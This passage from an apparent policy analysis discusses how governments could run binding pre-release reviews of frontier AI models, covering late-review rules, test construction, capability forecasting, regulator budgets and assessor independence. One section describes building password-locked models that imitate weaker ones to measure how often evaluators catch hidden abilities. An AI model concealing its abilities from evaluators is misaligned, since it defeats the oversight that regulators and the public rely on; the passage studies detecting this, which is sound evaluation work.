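A review can end without an answer, and the law must then permit the model, give the evaluator more time, or keep the model off the market. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator does 20 reviews a year and four are unfinished at the deadline, including one of a dangerous model. Suppose also that an extension would let the evaluator finish three of the four, and that every finished review reaches the right verdict.

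| Rule | Dangerous models released without a finished review | Acceptable models kept waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic permission | One a year | None |
| One extension, then automatic permission | One every four years | Three a year, until the end of the extension at most |
| Refusal until the review is finished | None | Three a year, with no limit on the wait |

The example assumes that a quarter of the late cases are dangerous. Late cases are probably dangerous more often than cases that finish on time, because difficult models, like difficult drugs, take longer to assess. Automatic permission therefore releases the models that most need further assessment.

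Letting a developer release a model if the deadline passes without a verdict also rewards stalling. A developer that answers questions slowly, or supplies a faulty version of the model, becomes more likely to reach the deadline without one. OpenAI's blueprint has this weakness, since a late evaluator can't delay a release. So does Anthropic's leaked bill, because a government with an unfinished evaluation would struggle to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Even a finished evaluation might not be enough, because proof that a model can break into a utility is strong evidence of danger but doesn't show that an attack is about to happen.

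If a model is refused by default when the review window ends, the developer has good reason to cooperate, but the evaluator has little reason to hurry. Officials could also block a model without explanation by never finishing the review. Critics feared something close to this after June 2026. The law could discourage this by making delay costly for the agency, for example by requiring it to refund part of the developer's fee when a review runs late.

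An open-ended refusal may also be unlawful in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting a model's open release or customers' access to it would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials stop speech before it happens. They think the Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to grant a licence or go to court within a short, specified period. Courts have not settled whether that rule applies to AI models, but a law that set a firm end date for the review and provided a quick route to court would be much easier to defend.

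A conditional extension avoids most of these problems. The evaluator could have one extra period of, say, 15 working days if it named the unfinished test in writing and explained what result would change the decision. Time the developer wasted wouldn't count toward the limit. After that, the government would have to clear the model, refuse it with reasons or ask a court for more time.

The developer could still give some users access to the model during the extension. GPT-5.6 went to a small group of partners for about 12 days before its broad launch, and a law could make a similar limited release the default when a review runs late. Like any gradual deployment, this would suit a closed model with working safeguards better than one that users might use to build a weapon, unless the developer had vetted every user.

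The law should treat late reviews differently depending on what is being released. Automatic permission is reasonable for a small update to a model that has already had a full review, because the evaluator can still object later and the developer can restore the old version. A developer that plans to publish the weights should have to wait for a finished review or a court's decision.

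## Preparing the tests before the law needs them

Rules for late reviews matter much less if the evaluator usually finishes on time, which depends on work that starts long before the model arrives. The 21-day schedule described earlier assumes that the tests already exist, but a new regulator would have to build most of them. Khan argues that OpenAI's blueprint describes in single sentences what would take several years to build.

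### The order of building

Threat models must come first, because the designer uses them to choose which steps to test. The evaluator then needs a private bank of tasks for those steps. If a task and its solution are on the internet, a model may have trained on them, and a high score may show only memorization. Staff can write the tasks on offline computers and publish just a few examples. Tasks can also leak during a review. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer gets a copy of every task, so the access agreement should forbid keeping the tasks or training on them. Even with that agreement, saving some tasks for the final runs is prudent.

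Next, experts attempt the tasks so that the evaluator knows how hard the tasks are. If three experts attempt each of 30 tasks and every attempt takes 20 hours, the work takes 1,800 hours, or ten weeks for six people at 30 hours a week.

Officials can then agree on thresholds. Evaluators can work out which score corresponds to one successful attack every ten years, but elected politicians should decide whether that risk is tolerable. They should make that decision before anyone sees a frontier model's score, or the argument will be about that model and its owner.

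The evaluator also needs software that runs the model and records what it does, and secure computers to run it on. Both need trial runs so that the regulator can find faults before its verdicts have legal force. The Zero Energy test had a setup mistake that gave the models extra access, and the ranges UK AISI used in July 2026 let agents reach real people.

Hiring and access agreements should start first because they take a long time. The durations in the table are invented, except for the five months UK AISI spent on Zero Energy.

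| What must exist | What must come first | Months | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | Funding | 4 | 4 |
| Secure computing | Funding | 9 | 9 |
| Access agreements | Core staff | 4 | 8 |
| Threat models | Core staff | 2 | 6 |
| Private tasks | Threat models | 5 | 11 |
| Tested software | Private tasks and secure computing | 2 | 13 |
| Human baselines | Private tasks | 3 | 14 |
| Agreed thresholds | Human baselines | 1 | 15 |
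| Trial reviews | Everything above | 4 | 19 |

The first binding review could take place after 19 months. Secure computing could arrive four months late without delaying the review, but any delay in hiring would delay the whole schedule.

The tests would also be going out of date by then. The designers start writing tasks in month 6, and the first binding review comes 13 months later. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in the late 2026 trend, it grows about twelvefold in that time. The designers therefore have to write tasks far beyond what current models can do and keep writing new ones after the reviews begin.

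The think tank IFP is more optimistic and expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so that CAISI could hire many engineers early and later move them to other work. Cyber tests seem unlikely to last that long, since two models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it. IFP also wants CAISI to build tests that check foreign models for backdoors, and those may last longer.

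### Testing the tests

An evaluator can rehearse a whole review on a model that is already public. The staff work to the deadline without looking up what others have found, write a verdict, and then compare it with what outsiders have got the model to do since its release. If outsiders got it to do far more, the evaluator's elicitation is too weak or its safety margin too small. Models with public weights suit this because the evaluator needs no permission to test them. CAISI has had some practice, since NIST lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But these models tend to trail the best American ones, so they are of little use for trying out the hardest tests.

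Evaluators can measure how often they miss a hidden ability by testing models made so that their abilities are already known. Public models are unsuitable because nobody knows for certain which hidden abilities they have. A colleague outside the review team trains a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The team then receives, say, 40 models but not the password. Of these, 20 have a locked ability and 20 really are weak.

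Suppose the team finds 18 of the 20 locked abilities. That is a catch rate of 90%, but with so few models the true rate could be as low as 72% (the 95% lower bound). If one low-scoring model in ten is hiding something and the team raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is hiding something from 10% to about 1% with a 90% catch rate, or about 3% with a 72% one. The team's results on the 20 weak models show how often it raises false alarms.

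Separate teams should also test the same model without sharing prompts or tools until both have finished. If one team's crossing rate is typically twice the other's across several trials, a single team's score of 6% on the utility test could easily have been 12% with another team, above the 10% trigger. A regulator that can afford only one team should then probably act at 5%. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* provides some groundwork for such comparisons. It announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations from a network of government bodies that CAISI founded in 2024.

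Finally, for every model it clears, an evaluation team could record the probability that somebody will demonstrate the dangerous ability within a year, then compare its predictions with what happens. If the team gives 5% each time, the ability should be demonstrated in about one of every 20 cleared models. If it is demonstrated in four or more of 20, the team is almost certainly overconfident, because accurate predictions would produce that result only 1.6% of the time. This check is slow, and it provides little evidence about a model that nobody has tried hard to misuse. But it is the most direct check on the whole review, because it covers the thresholds and elicitation as well as the tasks.

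### Forecasting a model's abilities

Test builders have to guess what models will be able to do by the time the tests are ready. The usual method is to train several small models the same way as the planned large one, plot their results against the computing power used, and extend the line.

Forecasting from smaller models works very well for training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described accurately forecasting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But a regulator can't tell from the loss whether a model could break into a utility's computer systems.

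Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast partly because an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, and the model has the same chance of succeeding at each step, regardless of how it did on the others.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

A forecaster who looked only at completed attacks would see almost none until the model was about 90% reliable, and then a sudden jump. Zero Energy produced a jump like this between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters should therefore track the number of steps completed, which rises earlier and more smoothly.

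Forecasts based on past trends have recently been too low. UK AISI's November 2025 estimate implied that the length of cyber tasks models could complete would grow 1.7-fold in six months. Its February 2026 estimate implied 2.4-fold growth, and newer models then exceeded that too. An overall trend can also be a poor guide to a single skill, such as avoiding detection, which hardly improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

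Forecasts from small models may become less useful if developers keep getting more of their gains from later training and from extra computation during use, because a trend line fitted to the first stage of training doesn't account for either. The evaluator can improve the forecast by testing checkpoints during training. Forecasts are still much too unreliable to use for approving a model, but they are good enough for deciding which tests to build and when to hire people.

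### What the public bodies have built

CAISI has little money for any of this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, apparently because it counted half of a two-year $10 million loan to CAISI as part of CAISI's funding. The table uses these reports and the bodies' own figures. A dash means these sources give no figure.

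| Body | Funding | Staff | Models evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | – |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 30 by late 2025 |
| EU AI Office | – | More than 140, with about 40 working on AI safety | – |

Transformer reported that many consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. In April, however, the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before the June export controls, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision to impose them.

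IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its present tasks and at least $84 million to do all of them. The president requested $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 budget. IFP based its estimates on conversations with evaluation organisations and a comparison of staff numbers at similar bodies. None of these figures includes the cost of deciding whether to approve models, which isn't one of CAISI's tasks.

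UK AISI has far more resources. The institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, early access to leading models, and free evaluation software, Inspect, that other evaluators can use. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but didn't give the period it covers. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, or about 15 a year. Many of those evaluations were probably much shorter than a four-week review, like the one of Opus 4.6, which took three working days.

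The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It can require access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), but it has few staff to do either. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two counts may come from different dates. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, about four times either count.

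The office began by asking for documents. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Besides its money problems, the office has had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described a period when the office had more than 125 staff but had not yet appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

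Other countries are generally in a similar position. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries based on public information. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying what companies do.

### How many teams a regulator needs

Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and each review takes one team four weeks. The reviews would take 96 team-weeks a year. If each team works 46 weeks a year, the regulator needs just over two teams.

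Two teams would fall a little further behind every year. Even three would often be too few, because releases don't arrive evenly. If developers submitted models at random times and every review began immediately, more than three reviews would be under way about 12% of the time and more than four about 4% of the time. Real releases are probably more clustered, because companies respond to each other's launches. A regulator with a strict deadline should plan for about five teams or agree with developers on a submission schedule. Screening out minor updates would reduce the load, though the screening would also require staff.

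A team that covers cyber attacks, biology, loss of control and automated research might need 12 people. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so five teams would cost $21 million a year. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 28 people to do all of its work. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI includes $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field, enough for about 39 people, and $24.6 million for building tests and standards, enough for about 70. Nearly two people would build tests and standards for every one who runs evaluations or monitors the field, which seems sensible, particularly if tests stop being useful sooner than IFP expects.

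The plan's computing budget seems more likely to fall short. IFP sets it at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or nearly $6 million a year, which gives each of 24 reviews about $240,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price the budget for one review would pay for about 1,400 runs. But if harder tests cost ten times as much per run, it would pay for only about 140, fewer than the 300 in the earlier example of a final test. In MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), UK AISI cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A regulator that runs out of money for computing will tend to underestimate what the models it tests can do.

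### Who should do the testing

OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models itself and to certify private assessors for regular checks on developers. The draft Great American AI Act would rely more on private assessors. According to Transformer, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit models, and developers would have to hire one but would not be bound by its recommendations.

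Khan questions the need for private assessors. The American government uses them to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to assess. With only about five frontier developers, government testers could start sooner and would be harder to capture, since an assessor paid by a developer has a reason to please it. The load calculation supports this, because a regulator that could recruit and supervise a market of certified assessors could probably recruit five teams. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testers may make sense as model versions and internal uses multiply.

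The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models against the NSA's classified standard. Federal agencies would still decide. The centres are private bodies that work almost entirely for the government. They already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers' money. They would give the NSA a competent critic. But their sponsor would be the Defense Department, which may want to use the models itself, so they would be much more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation also cites their record in cybersecurity and AI, but that doesn't show they could run a biological uplift study.

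If a law does use private assessors, the regulator should certify them based on results. It could give each applicant the set of 40 models described above and require a minimum catch rate. That would be a better guide than a list of qualifications, though the regulator would have to make new models for each round. The EU AI Office has begun to consider the question, holding a workshop that is reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Developers could pay into a common fund and the regulator could choose the assessor, so that no assessor would lose its next contract for reporting unfavorable results.

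For a first binding regime, it seems best to have government teams do the final runs, research centres build and host the secure simulations, and private assessors handle small updates and periodic checks.

### Secret tests and published results

Secret tests are harder to train for and reveal nothing to attackers. But fewer people can check them for errors, and evaluators in allied countries may not be able to repeat them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes CAISI, under its new name, as the lead for unclassified evaluations, while the June order gave the classified cyber tests to a group of security agencies. If a review needs both kinds of test, staff in one agency must be cleared to see the other's tests and results. Khan doubts that workable arrangements for this exist, and thinks sharing classified material may be a much larger problem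 than gathering it.

The two could divide the work by what each test contains. The few tasks that need real intelligence about a weapon or a known flaw in a power grid should be classified. The rest can be kept private without being classified, which lets the evaluator hire people without clearances and compare results with UK AISI. The regulator can publish the method, the number of tasks, the pass mark and a few retired examples.

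Recent American policy on publishing test results has gone the wrong way. On 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre can't have stopped publishing everything, since NIST lists later items, including draft guidance on uplift studies open for comment until 22 February 2027. But if evaluators don't publish their verdicts on American models, outsiders can't compare them with later events. A regulator could delay publication until after a model's release and leave out details that would help attackers.

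### Help from the companies

Evaluators need developers' help because the companies have the models, the computing power and many of the people who know how to test them. But these companies also want their models to pass. In Khan's view, a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks amounts to an industry regime, and whoever defines the measure of self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous.

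Khan would let companies contribute if their methods are published, their work is independently validated and the public body has final authorship. In practice, a developer could suggest tasks and point out faults in old ones, but it shouldn't choose which tasks go into the bank or set the pass mark. Khan adds that an agency can't rewrite binding requirements at will, because American law requires it to give public notice, take comments and explain its reasons. This process protects against quiet lobbying but is slow. A law could require it for the thresholds and leave evaluators free to replace tasks when they become too easy for new models.

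People are harder to separate than documents, because a good evaluator has often worked at a frontier company and could easily earn more by going back. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's disclosure law into practice, lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though they aren't evidence of bias in the report. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between evaluators and AI companies. Long waiting periods would put off recruits, so it may be better to pay well and bar staff from reviewing a former employer's models.

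A government can also undermine its own evaluator's independence. According to ABC News, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. CAISI's official role creates a milder conflict of interest, since NIST calls it industry's "primary point of contact" and also assigns it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An approval body should have a director with a fixed term, and it should have no duty to promote the companies it reviews.

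### Waiting for better methods or legislating first

The case for waiting is that a binding review with poor tests could be worse than none. It would delay good models, officially clear dangerous ones, and perhaps write a bad method into law. Khan is most worried about a federal law that cancels state laws immediately and leaves its own tests for later. California's disclosure law already applies, so canceling it before the federal tests are ready might reduce protection for several years.

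But nobody can say when the methods will be mature enough, and models will keep improving in the meantime. If the length of tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about a hundred times as long after a two-year delay. Better methods for testing today's models might be of little use by then.

Waiting also improves the methods less than one might hope. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists lack consensus from those where organisations don't follow practices that experts already agree on. More research should help with a lack of consensus, but a legal duty is a more obvious remedy for poor practice. Much of what is missing, such as access to models and records of incidents, must also come from companies, which may have no reason to provide it unless a law requires them to. *Trust but Verify* makes a similar argument for California's law, which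 has companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

Funding for CAISI and a requirement to test models can each be delayed indefinitely while legislators wait for the other. In late June 2026, Representative Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because it wasn't possible to know what the centre would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. OpenAI's proposal would make evaluations mandatory once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but CAISI can't build that capacity without money, and legislators are reluctant to provide the money before they know what CAISI will have to do.

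It seems better to legislate first and let binding reviews start later, one danger at a time. The law could begin with funding, access to models and trial reviews that can't block a release. Reviews for a particular danger would become binding once the evaluator passed tests set out in the law, for example finding at least 18 of 20 hidden abilities, getting results from two teams within a factor of two of each other, and finishing four trial reviews on schedule. Reviews for cyber attacks would probably become binding first, and those for loss of control much later. State laws on each danger would stay in force until its reviews became binding.

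A condition like this also needs a deadline, because a government that disliked the reviews could keep the evaluator from ever qualifying by denying it resources. If the evaluator hadn't qualified to test for cyber attack capabilities within, say, two years, an independent auditor could report publicly on what was missing. Developers would then have to hold back any model that their own tests put above the threshold until the evaluator qualified.
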